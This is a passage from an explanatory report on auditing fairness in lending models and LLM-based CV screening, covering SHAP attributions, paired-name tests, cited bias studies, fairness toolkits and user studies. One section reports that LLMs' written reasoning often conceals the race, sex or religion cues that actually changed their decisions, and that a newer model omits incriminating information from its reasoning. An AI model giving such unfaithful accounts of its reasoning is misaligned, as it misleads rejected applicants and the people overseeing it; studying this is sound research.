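|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Missed payments | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Years at address | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Postcode | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

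A few further checks belong underneath.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Not an input, so it has no share. This is not evidence of fairness |
| Method | SHAP on the decision, with comparison records drawn from both groups |
| Diagnostic model with ethnicity added | Postcode's share of the main gap falls from 0.04 to 0.01 |
| LIME lists sent to rejected applicants | LIME agrees with the model for 94% of group A and 88% of group B. Its approval gap is 0.19, not 0.25 |

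The reader should start with the totals, which must match the gaps counted directly from the decisions. If they don't, the tool has probably explained the score or estimated the Shapley values too roughly.

In the rows above, postcode has the largest share of the main gap but does little to separate repayers from defaulters. Based on the diagnostic model, it seems to be mostly a proxy for ethnicity. Missed payments account for 0.09 of the gap in approvals but only 0.02 of the gap among repayers, and they are by far the most useful feature. The lender has a good reason to keep them, although it should check that it records them the same way for both groups.

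To find out how much the main gap would fall without postcode, the lender has to retrain the model and measure the gap again. The fall may not be exactly 0.04, because the shares describe the present model, and a retrained one might rely more on years at the address.

Small shares may be due to chance. The interval for the main gap runs from 0.03 to 0.17, so the 0.01 for years at the address probably isn't worth discussing. The tool should give an interval for each share as well as for the total. As the SHAP article notes, a share can be statistically clearer than the total, because it isolates one feature from the variation in the others.

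The LIME row shows that LIME matches the model less often for group B, so rejected applicants from that group are more likely to get reasons that don't fit the decision. The lender could send them SHAP values for all four features instead.

Running the same split on no. 31, the random forest that the lender passed over, would show which features account for its smaller gap. The lender would still need the experiment described earlier to find out which design choice made the gap smaller.

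## Applying the requirements to language models

The lender can remove postcode from its data, retrain its boosted trees and measure the gap again. An employer that screens CVs with a large language model (LLM) usually can't do this, because it only pays to use a model that a developer has already trained. The developer first trains the LLM to predict the next word in vast amounts of text (pre-training), then to follow instructions and behave as the developer wants (post-training).

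The employer still chooses the model and may fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples such as past CVs. It also writes the prompt, the instructions that accompany each CV, and sets the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the answer. If it asks the model for a score, it sets the cutoff for an interview. The selection requirement can apply to these choices as it does to the depth of a tree.

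### A grid for CV screening

One part of the measurement is easier with an LLM. The employer can submit the same CV twice with only the name changed, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the name. Suppose b of n pairs get an interview only with the White-sounding name, and c only with the Black-sounding one. The gap is (b − c)/n, and McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain it:

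χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If 1,000 pairs give b = 40 and c = 20, χ² is 6.0 and the gap is 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 3.5.

Three models, each with and without fine-tuning, four prompts and two temperatures make 48 configurations, or 96,000 requests for 1,000 pairs. As with the lender's thresholds, extra cutoffs cost nothing if the model returns scores. The employer can then split the variance with functional ANOVA, as the lender did. Here is an invented corner of such a grid, showing the interview rate for White-sounding names minus the rate for Black-sounding ones, in percentage points:

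| | Short prompt | Company details added | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0 | −8 | −4 |
| Model Y | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | −5 | −2 |

The prompt explains 64% of the variance, the model 29% and their interaction 7%. Model Y's average gap is zero only because its two gaps cancel out.

Temperature can hide or exaggerate a gap. If the probability of a "yes" is 0.52 with one name and 0.48 with the other, a model at temperature 0 always gives the more likely answer, so only the first applicant gets an interview. At temperature 1, the gap is only 4 percentage points. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.80, there is no gap at temperature 0 and a 10-point gap at temperature 1. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of simulated court decisions, found significant bias at both settings but noticeably less at temperature 1.

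The employer should also submit some identical CVs twice to see how often the answer changes by chance. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) made a similar comparison for LLMs that grade call-centre staff. Claude 4 Sonnet's verdict flipped in 5.41% of cases when identity details changed, against a baseline of 1.33%. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 10.88% and 9.00%, so most of its flips were probably noise. A flip rate also doesn't measure the gap between groups, because flips in opposite directions cancel out when group results are compared.

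A paired test measures only the effect of the cue that changes. Real applicants' CVs also differ in other ways, some of which may be proxies, so the employer still needs the actual interview rates for each group. To calculate an equal opportunity difference, it would also need to know which applicants were qualified.

### How gaps vary with the prompt and the model

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) took a bias test that LLMs were passing and made it more realistic. Karvonen and Marks started with 111 résumés from IT workers, changed the names to signal race and sex, and included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap between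 Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 points, even though the prompt still included an instruction not to discriminate.

Adding details about Meta to the prompt produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the models answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason first removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under that instruction, so Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. Whenever the added context produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

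Testing one part of the prompt at a time would have missed these interactions.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) instead kept one prompt and changed the model. Fourteen models each judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for real US job postings, answering yes or no at temperature 0. The table gives the White-minus-Black difference, in percentage points, for five of them.

| Model | Released | Gap |
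|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, from favouring White candidates to favouring Black ones or neither. The older generation consists of a single model, so the evidence for a trend is weak. There is much stronger evidence that the choice of model matters. An employer that moved from the smaller Llama model to the larger one would have removed almost all of a 3-point gap. Across models, the gap between men and women ranged from 1.92 points in favour of men to 5.80 in favour of women.

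Asking a model for a different output can change which group it favors. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. All five models gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%, both when assigned the role of a regular recruiter and when assigned that of a senior HR expert. Changing the role widened the gap in some models and narrowed it in others. However, the male versions also contained words such as "decisive", while the female versions contained words such as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues kept all other wording identical on 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the HR expert role.

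*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) reports little or no bias in four models from names signalling race, ethnicity or Indian caste. The study used 210 résumés and six ways of asking for a judgment. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgments did, while comparisons between candidates depended on which candidate came first. Published results vary so much that an employer can't rely on them instead of testing its own model and prompt.

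### Does the written reasoning mention race or sex?

An LLM can write out its reasons before it answers, which might seem to make a separate explanation tool unnecessary. A researcher can check this by finding the pairs of prompts where changing the name changed the decision, then reading the reasons the LLM gave.

Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. The decision flipped for 63 résumés, and the reasoning acknowledged race or sex in none of them, which is still compatible with a true acknowledgment rate of up to about 5%. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o also found no mention of race or sex in the reasons given by three other models with significant gaps.

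*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) later tested seven models on the same set of résumés. An LLM suggested features that might affect a decision and wrote versions of each résumé with more or less of each feature. The paper counted a feature as an unmentioned bias if it had a significant effect but the models cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. It found unmentioned biases in favour of women in five models and in favour of Black-associated names in five, mostly of 3 to 5 points.

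The same problem appeared in loan decisions. Adding a sentence about an applicant's religion shifted Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 points in favour of minority religions, but the model cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version and acceptable in the other, so a rejected applicant who read the reasoning would think the debt was the problem.

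Grok 4.1 Fast was the exception, mentioning one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But the method counts even a remark that a feature is irrelevant as a mention, so a mention doesn't prove that the feature influenced the response. A feature can also influence a response without being mentioned. The software that detected mentions agreed with human judges 84% of the time.

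More training in reasoning may not make models more open about their biases. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a similar model without that training and found the same number of unmentioned biases in loan decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, states that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. This is a reason not to assume that newer models will be more open about discrimination, though the finding isn't about discrimination specifically.

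### Comparing models before and after training

An employer can't repeat post-training, but some developers publish versions of a model from before and after it. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten such pairs in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, a study of 29 models and 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates whose CVs stated their sex, their race and whether they had a disability. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much weight the models put on each characteristic.

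| Characteristic | Change in its weight after post-training |
|---|---|
| Advantage for women | +396% |
| Advantage for Black candidates | +413% |
| Penalty for disability | +152% |
| Qualifications | +235% to +352% |

The percentages are large because the weights started out small. Across all the post-trained models, a woman competing with an otherwise identical man would get the job about 53% of the time, and a disabled candidate competing with a non-disabled one about 48%.

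The last row affects how the gaps should be interpreted. Before post-training, the models barely responded to qualifications and chose almost at random, so they had little room to show large gaps. After post-training, the advantages for women and Black candidates were roughly 10% to 50% larger relative to the weight on qualifications, while the disability penalty was smaller by about a quarter or more. The larger absolute effects still matter to applicants, but much of the increase may have come from the models learning to use the information in CVs.

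Wang and colleagues also examined the internal states of three of the pairs. They changed one label on a CV, such as disability status, and measured how far this moved the model's internal state towards choosing that candidate at each layer. In Olmo-3-32B, post-training shifted the final layer's response by +0.440 for race, +0.267 for sex and −0.083 for disability. Measuring each layer shows where in the network a label begins to affect the choice, but not which training step is responsible. Olmo's published safety training data contain less material advocating equality for disabled people than for women or racial minorities. This is a plausible explanation for the different result for disability, but nobody tested it by retraining the model on more balanced data.

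Few others seem to have used such comparisons to study group gaps. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general method, which learns a shared set of internal features for the original and fine-tuned models and identifies those that changed. Its test cases include false facts and a word-guessing game, but not disparities between groups. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) measures how compactly each layer encodes gender before and after fine-tuning on biographies. A model can encode gender without using it in a decision, so such a measure alone can't explain a gap.

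Changing the internal state and watching the decisions gives stronger evidence. Karvonen and Marks averaged four open models' internal states for inputs signalling each group, and used the difference to find a direction u associated with race or sex. They then moved every state v to a neutral midpoint b along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, so these directions must have contributed to the decisions. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

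An employer that fine-tunes a model itself can compare the model's outputs before and after. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) did this for models that convert text into numbers for job recommendations. Fine-tuning one of them by knowledge distillation, which trains a model to imitate another, significantly increased gender bias across 28 professions. A larger model fine-tuned the same way also showed more bias, but it was compared with a smaller original, so size may explain part of the difference.

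### What system cards disclose

For most commercial models, the public account of training is the system card, the developer's report on the model's safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has sections on political even-handedness and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). BBQ contains questions about people from different social groups and tests whether the model relies on stereotypes when the text doesn't contain the answer.

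A BBQ score would arguably satisfy the metric requirement, but it doesn't measure who gets an interview. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested had almost no gap in interview rates between groups until the prompt became realistic, so a good score on a general benchmark is weak evidence that an employer's own system is fair.

OpenAI opens the GPT-6 Astra card with seven points about safety, including cybersecurity, jailbreaks and monitoring. None of the seven points is about differences between demographic groups.

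The cards' accounts of training contain little that would help with the selection requirement. Anthropic describes its data sources, filtering and post-training in general terms, and OpenAI mentions diverse datasets and reinforcement learning. Neither account links a training choice to a difference in treatment between groups. Anthropic states that its scores come from the final snapshots of the model unless otherwise specified, but readers would need scores for earlier snapshots to tell whether the choice of version affected bias.

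Developers could supply this because they have the earlier versions. They could run the same paired hiring test on the model before post-training, after it, and at each snapshot they considered releasing. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues for evaluating general-purpose systems under different design decisions, because nobody can foresee every use and set one fairness target for all.

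The employer also needs to know when its model changes. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so a product name doesn't always identify a fixed model. The employer should include the exact version in its selection record, alongside the prompt, temperature and cutoff, and rerun its grid whenever any of them changes.

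## How to judge a tool: feature checklists and tests with users

An employer that has to rerun such a grid, or a lender that wants to examine its own model, will probably look for a tool. Either can judge a tool with a checklist of functions or by testing what people can do with it. A checklist is quicker, but a function is of little use if nobody can interpret its output.

### The 2021 rubric test

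Alikhademi and colleagues applied their nine-item rubric to four ways of explaining a model. They used ProPublica's COMPAS data, with 6,167 records and eight features such as age, race and earlier arrests. They trained three models to predict the rating that COMPAS gave each defendant. Logistic regression reached 74.52% accuracy, a neural network 73.76% and a random forest 71.88%.

For the random forest, they used the feature importance scores built into scikit-learn, a Python library. For logistic regression, they used the model's coefficients. They explained the neural network with LIME and with AI Explainability 360, an IBM toolkit with more than nine explanation methods. A tool passed an item if at least one of its features satisfied it.

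| Item | Random forest importance | LIME | AI Explainability 360 | Logistic regression coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced data | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influential variables | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data-processing problems | No | No | No | No |
| Sensitive attributes | No | No | No | No |
| Influence of model selection and optimisation | No | No | No | No |
| Accuracy equity | No | No | Yes | No |
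| Target audience | No | No | Yes | No |
| Presentation of explanations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Variety of explanations | No | No | Yes | No |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The one tool that met the metric requirement, through the item on accuracy equity, was AI Explainability 360.

The outputs were partly informative. The coefficients showed that being under 25 and being African American raised the chance of a high-risk rating the most. The random forest's scores ranked the features but didn't show whether each one raised or lowered the risk. For one defendant, LIME attributed the high-risk prediction to having more than four earlier offences, the length of a jail stay, and being 45 or younger.

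Alikhademi and colleagues acknowledge that a "yes" in the table shows only that a function exists. AI Explainability 360, for example, got a "yes" for imbalanced data because it can find outliers, which may indicate an imbalance. The researchers warn that the tool may still miss larger problems such as selection bias.

Two of the marks are hard to trust. The table credits LIME with identifying imbalanced data, but the text states that LIME cannot detect problems of biased data and that its results closely resemble those of logistic regression. Without that mark, the columns for LIME and logistic regression would be identical, so the error is probably in the table. The paper also doesn't explain which feature of AI Explainability 360 earned the mark for accuracy equity, so readers can't check the only success on the metric requirement. It says only that the toolkit's high score is unsurprising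 because IBM also built AI Fairness 360. That is a separate toolkit, and someone who installed only AI Explainability 360 would not have its metrics.

There was also little for the tools to find in these models. Nobody had tuned the random forest or the logistic regression, and all three models learned to predict COMPAS's ratings rather than actual reoffending. Calculating an equal opportunity difference from them would have meant taking those ratings as the truth, although ProPublica had accused COMPAS of bias.

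The totals can mislead too, because every item counts the same. A tool that passed all seven items on data and presentation would score higher than every tool in the table, even if it showed nothing about model selection or the fairness gap.

All four tools work only from the finished model, so the finding that no tool met the selection requirement is more reliable than the test used to reach it.

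### A graded checklist

Four grades would tell a buyer more than yes or no.

| Grade | Selection requirement | Metric requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The tool shows one finished model and nothing about alternatives | The tool doesn't compare groups |
| Data available | The tool shows several candidates or versions, but the user has to work out what each choice changed | The tool provides predictions and group membership, but the user has to calculate the metric |
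| Computed | The tool calculates how much the choices changed the model's behaviour, or how far near-best models differ | The tool calculates at least one group fairness metric for the whole test set |
| Explained with uncertainty | The tool also lists the candidates, shows how much the random seed matters, and puts the effect on the fairness gap into words | The tool also gives each group's size and rate, an interval for the gap, and a plain definition of the metric |

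The next table applies these grades to eight tools.

| Tool | Source of the description | Selection requirement | Metric requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2016 paper and 2021 rubric test | Absent | Absent |
| SHAP | 2017 paper and online documentation | Absent | Computed, for differences in average output |
| AI Explainability 360 | 2021 rubric test | Absent | Computed at best |
| Aequitas | Harrison and colleagues, 2019 | Absent | Computed |
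| AI Fairness 360 | Harrison and colleagues, 2019 | Data available: a model before and after one correction | Computed |
| What-If Tool | Harrison and colleagues, 2019 | Data available: the user can explore the effects of tuning | Computed |
| Parfait-ML | Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues, 2022 | Computed: links hyperparameters to bias | Computed |
| ARSA ML | Woźnica and colleagues, 2026 | Computed: differences among near-best models, but not in fairness gaps | Absent unless the user adds a metric |

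The metric requirement is much easier to meet than the other one. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) list AI Fairness 360, the What-If Tool, Fairlearn, DALEX and Aequitas as notable open-source toolkits for assessing fairness, and say that such toolkits typically include only the commonly used metrics. The toolbox *meval* comes closer to the top grade because it provides intervals.

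No tool in the table reaches the top grade for the selection requirement. Parfait-ML comes closest, but it doesn't report any uncertainty with its answer.

ARSA ML gets its grade for a different kind of information, which is how much a person's prediction varies among near-best models. It takes models from the AutoML systems AutoGluon and H2O, or from elsewhere after conversion, and displays its results in an interactive application. For each person, it can give the "viable prediction range", which runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any near-best model predicts. If the threshold for a loan were 0.50, some of these models would approve an applicant with a range of 0.35 to 0.72 and others would not. A lender could count how many people in groups A and B have ranges that cross the threshold to learn whether decisions about one group depend more on the choice of model.

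The package can also choose one model from those that are near-best on two measures, by maximising a weighted sum of the two. The user can set the weights or let the package derive them from the distribution of the scores. If one of the measures is a fairness metric, the lender should set the weights itself, because the distribution of the scores is unrelated to how much a fairness gap matters to the people it affects.

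Each grade applies to one version of a tool, and some of these descriptions are several years old. Before relying on a grade, a buyer should redo the grading with the current documentation and record the version number and latest release date. The buyer should also check whether the software is still maintained, because an abandoned toolkit may calculate the right metric but fail to run with the lender's current models.

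### Spotting a bias without understanding it

A feature checklist can't show whether people draw the right conclusions from a tool. *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021) tested fairness toolkits with 20 machine-learning practitioners, who used them to make important decisions in a simulated scenario. The toolkits strongly influenced those decisions, so a tool like this can do harm if its users misread it. The study found that the design and presentation of the results needed much improvement, and it used the practitioners' feedback to develop a separate rubric for fairness toolkits.

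Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly an algorithm suggests job vacancies to different groups. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, they tested how well people without technical training understand it. The dashboard displays four metrics, two for groups and two for individuals, and combines them into an overall score. The data described 10,000 invented candidates, with biases by age, gender and language fluency built in so that the researchers could verify the results. The participants were 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers.

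Each participant chose an attribute and named the group that experienced the most bias. Of the 70 participants, 42 were right, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the attribute ("gender") instead of the group. The success rate was 60%, with a 95% interval from just under 50% to about 71%. The task was fairly easy because FairAware's home page displays the three groups with the most bias, so participants who chose a relevant attribute could read the answer off the screen.

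They did much worse on a quiz about what the metrics and the overall score meant. The median result was 39.6% before they used the dashboard for its main tasks and 43.2% afterwards, a gain of less than half a point out of 12.5. The improvement was statistically significant across all participants, but not among the human resources employees alone. Everyone took the same quiz twice and there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

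Quiz results did not predict who found the worst-off group. Verheyden and colleagues call time on task the only significant predictor, although they also report that successful participants tended to be younger. The link with time doesn't show that making people spend longer would help, because more motivated people may both take longer and do better.

Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. Their ratings of how well they understood the tool had a correlation of only 0.26 with their final quiz results, but 0.51 with how familiar they already were with fairness metrics. People who felt overwhelmed also rated their understanding lower, although their quiz results were not significantly worse. A company that asks its staff whether they understand a fairness dashboard will therefore learn more about how confident they are than about how well they understand it.

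Their opinions of the dashboard's parts were similarly unreliable. Seven people named a diagram of relationships between attributes as the most helpful part, but only two of them used it for its intended task. Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short questions into a tool, such as what would happen to the fairness score if a group's result got worse. The tool could then explain whatever the user got wrong.

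### The metrics people choose

Under the metric requirement, users can choose the metric. Luo, Nakao and colleagues studied how people without AI expertise make that choice. They recruited 30 people, mostly young, and analysed the 26 who judged fairness by the model's outcomes. The model, a logistic regression, classified people as having good or bad credit. Each participant decided which features to check for unfairness, which metric to use for each, and how large a gap to accept.

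They chose about six features on average. Gender, age and foreign-worker status were the most popular, but 15 people also chose whether the applicant had registered a telephone, which many of them thought irrelevant to creditworthiness. They produced 128 pairs of features and metrics. Counterfactual fairness, which checks whether a person's result would stay the same if only that feature changed, was the most common metric, used in 31 pairs. Another 28 pairs used metrics they had designed themselves, mostly by combining existing ones, and 20 used equal opportunity. Nobody chose demographic parity, which Luo and colleagues describe as one of the metrics AI experts use most.

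Participants also wanted very small gaps, with average limits of between 3.2% and 6% for the most common pairings, compared with the 10% or 20% that experts often allow. The test data contained only 200 people, too few to tell whether a model met such limits. With two groups of 100 people and approval rates of about 70% in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 13 percentage points either side of the estimate. A tool that lets people set a limit of 3% should show how much data they would need to check whether a model meets it.

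*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) let 18 people build their own fairness criteria. The prototype could handle rules about the model's results and rules about its workings, such as requiring gender to have zero importance or foreign-worker status to matter less than credit history. Participants created criteria of both kinds. This is a good reason to combine fairness metrics with explanations, but such a tool should show the gap between groups beside every rule about features, because the gap can remain even when gender has zero importance.

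Both studies were small, and a researcher was there to help. They show that people without technical training can make considered choices about fairness, but not that most of the public would make the same ones.

### Perceptions and decisions

People can think a model is fair when it isn't, and they can recognise that a model is unfair and still follow its advice. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Explanations, Fairness Perceptions, and Decisions*, therefore separate three things a study might measure: whether people perceive the model's procedure as fair, whether they rely on its recommendations, and whether error rates in the resulting decisions differ between groups. They found that earlier research had usually examined only some of these. A tool that raises trust might lead people to accept wrong recommendations, so users' high fairness ratings are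 not evidence of fair decisions.

An early study of perceptions is Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*. They recruited 160 crowd workers to judge predictions about reoffending. Some saw a model trained on the original COMPAS data, and others saw one trained on data that the researchers had altered to reduce racial bias. Each participant judged six cases with one of four types of explanation:

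- how strongly each feature influenced the model overall;
- how often people in the training data who shared each characteristic had the predicted outcome;
- what changes to this person's details would reverse the prediction;
- how often similar people had the predicted outcome.

Two of the six were borderline cases, in which the model trained on the original data would have made a different prediction if the person's race had been different. Participants rated these predictions as less fair than the rest, and they rated the model trained on altered data as fairer overall. The last two types of explanation, which are local, exposed the problem in borderline cases better than the global ones.

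The most direct of the four explanations stated that a different race would have reversed the prediction. It lowered fairness ratings only among participants who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of participants thought using race was fair or had no view. The difference by prior view is less secure than the other results, because the effect Dodge and colleagues expected was far from significant until they added prior views to the analysis. None of the explanations included a fairness metric, so the study can't show whether one would have helped the participants who saw no problem.

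*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) examined people's parole decisions directly. Its 48 participants decided whether to grant parole in three conditions: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's bias. The study measured the absolute difference between each person's accuracy for men and for women, and likewise for Black and white candidates, then averaged these differences across participants. These averages were smallest with the chart, and the study concludes that fairness explanations significantly reduced bias.

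The number of decisions could explain this result. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart. Someone who treats both groups alike will still be right more often for one of them by luck, but this difference shrinks, on average, with more decisions. The table compares the reported differences, in percentage points, with those expected from people who have a 60% chance of being right about each candidate.

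| Condition | Decisions per person | Expected from chance | Reported, by sex | Reported, by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 | 24.5 | 26.6 |
| With recommendation | 16 | 19 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| With recommendation and chart | 32 | 14 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

Chance alone would produce a decline of about the same size. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged the extra variability non-significant, but these figures suggest that it matters a great deal. The study therefore doesn't establish either that the chart made anyone fairer or that it was useless. Giving every condition the same number of decisions would have avoided the problem.

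The study also reports that positive predictive value, here the share of people denied parole who did reoffend, rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 63% when they had the chart. The 45% is odd because participants were right about 60% of the time on average. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who was right more than half the time would have a positive predictive value above 50%. The figure may be low because participants who denied parole to nobody were counted as zero, which would happen more often with 8 decisions than with 32.

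The AI's recommendations were simulated and right only half the time, and the bias scores were random, so participants could not benefit from using them well. When asked about the chart, participants identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. Usability scores fell from 75.8 out of 100 without AI to 65.2 with the chart.

### Has anyone shown users the selection history?

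No published study seems to have tested whether people find unfairness more easily when they can see which candidate models a team trained and how it chose between them. People may want this information, though. Luo, Nakao and colleagues include a list of requirements for fairness tools, drawn from earlier work with people without AI expertise, and one requirement is to show how the model was created and why modelling decisions were made. Their study didn't test whether this information helped.

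The closest experiment is in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which analysed survey responses from 358 US adults. Each considered one use of AI, such as detecting tumours, selecting people for tax audits or upgrading airline seats. Participants rated the system's fairness before and after learning that a second model agreed with human experts as often as the first but sometimes disagreed with it.

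Learning about the second model made people more likely to think that the results might be unfair, but no more likely to think that using a model was inappropriate. Their overall view of the system's fairness did not change significantly. When the two models disagreed, participants preferred to let a human expert decide, and strongly opposed choosing at random or using the original model. A lender does the latter when it keeps its most accurate model and ignores the others.

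Meyer and colleagues measured participants' opinions and gave them no hidden fault to find. The participants learned that one alternative existed, but did not see its fairness gap or the rule used to reject it. A selection record contains both, which might help people recognise an avoidable gap or might overwhelm them, as FairAware overwhelmed 22 of its 70 users.

### A test with planted faults

A tool's developer or buyer could test it by planting known faults in artificial data and counting how many people find them. The test below uses fictional lenders and three versions of a tool. The first shows accuracy and a SHAP chart. The second adds a fairness metric with its interval and the size of each group. The third adds to the second a short selection record, which lists the near-best candidates, their fairness gaps, and the date and wording of the selection rule. Comparing the first two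 versions tests the value of the metric requirement, and comparing the last two tests the value of the selection requirement.

Every participant examines five lenders in random order.

| Lender | What the researchers plant | What a careful user should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group B's incomes are recorded as lower than they are | Group B is worse off, income accounts for much of the gap, and someone should check the income records |
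| 2 | The chosen model has a gap of 0.10, and an equally accurate candidate has one of 0.03 | The lender could have avoided most of the gap |
| 3 | Every near-best candidate has a gap of about 0.10 | Choosing another of these candidates would not have helped much, so the data need attention |
| 4 | The measured gap is 0.10 but the true gap is zero, and group B contains only 50 people | There is too little data to tell |
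| 5 | No fault, and large groups with equal results | There is no sign of a problem |

The steps are as follows.

1. Check the planted faults before anyone takes part. The researchers should generate a very large sample from each artificial population and confirm that the gaps are what they intended.
2. Recruit the people who will use the tool at work, and assign each of them to one version at random. Record their prior views on using attributes such as race.
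3. Ask factual questions separately from moral ones. "Which group is less likely to get a loan?" has a right answer, but "Is this fair?" may not. Someone who notices a gap and sees nothing wrong with it has still read the tool correctly.
4. Ask which group is worse off, how large the gap is, what caused it, and which model the lender should use. Allow "can't tell" as an answer. Users of the first two versions can't know whether Lender 2 had a better candidate, so for them this is the correct answer about the effect of selection.
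5. Don't let the tool point out the worst-off group if the aim is to test whether people can find it.
6. Count false alarms as well as successes. Suppose 80% of one version's users report a fault when there is one, but 70% also report one at Lender 5. They are doing little better than people who always report a fault. A version with rates of 60% and 10% is much more useful.
7. Test understanding with the same short quiz before and after, in all three groups. Improvement among users of the basic version shows how much is due to practice. Ask people how confident they are, but report this separately.
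8. Repeat the test a few weeks later with new lenders, since a first session may say little about regular use.

The number of participants depends on how large a benefit the researchers want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70%, they need about 93 people per version, or 279 for three versions. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 390 per version. These figures apply to one comparison at the 5% significance level, so the researchers should decide in advance which comparison matters most.

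They should also decide in advance what counts as a pass. For instance, a lender might require the third version to raise the share of people who recognise Lender 2's avoidable gap by at least 20 percentage points over the second, without causing more false alarms at Lender 5. If it fails, the researchers can compare the answers for Lenders 2 and 3. People who blame model selection in both cases have noticed the list of candidates but haven't compared the gaps, so the developer could try replacing the list with a sentence that gives the range of the gaps.
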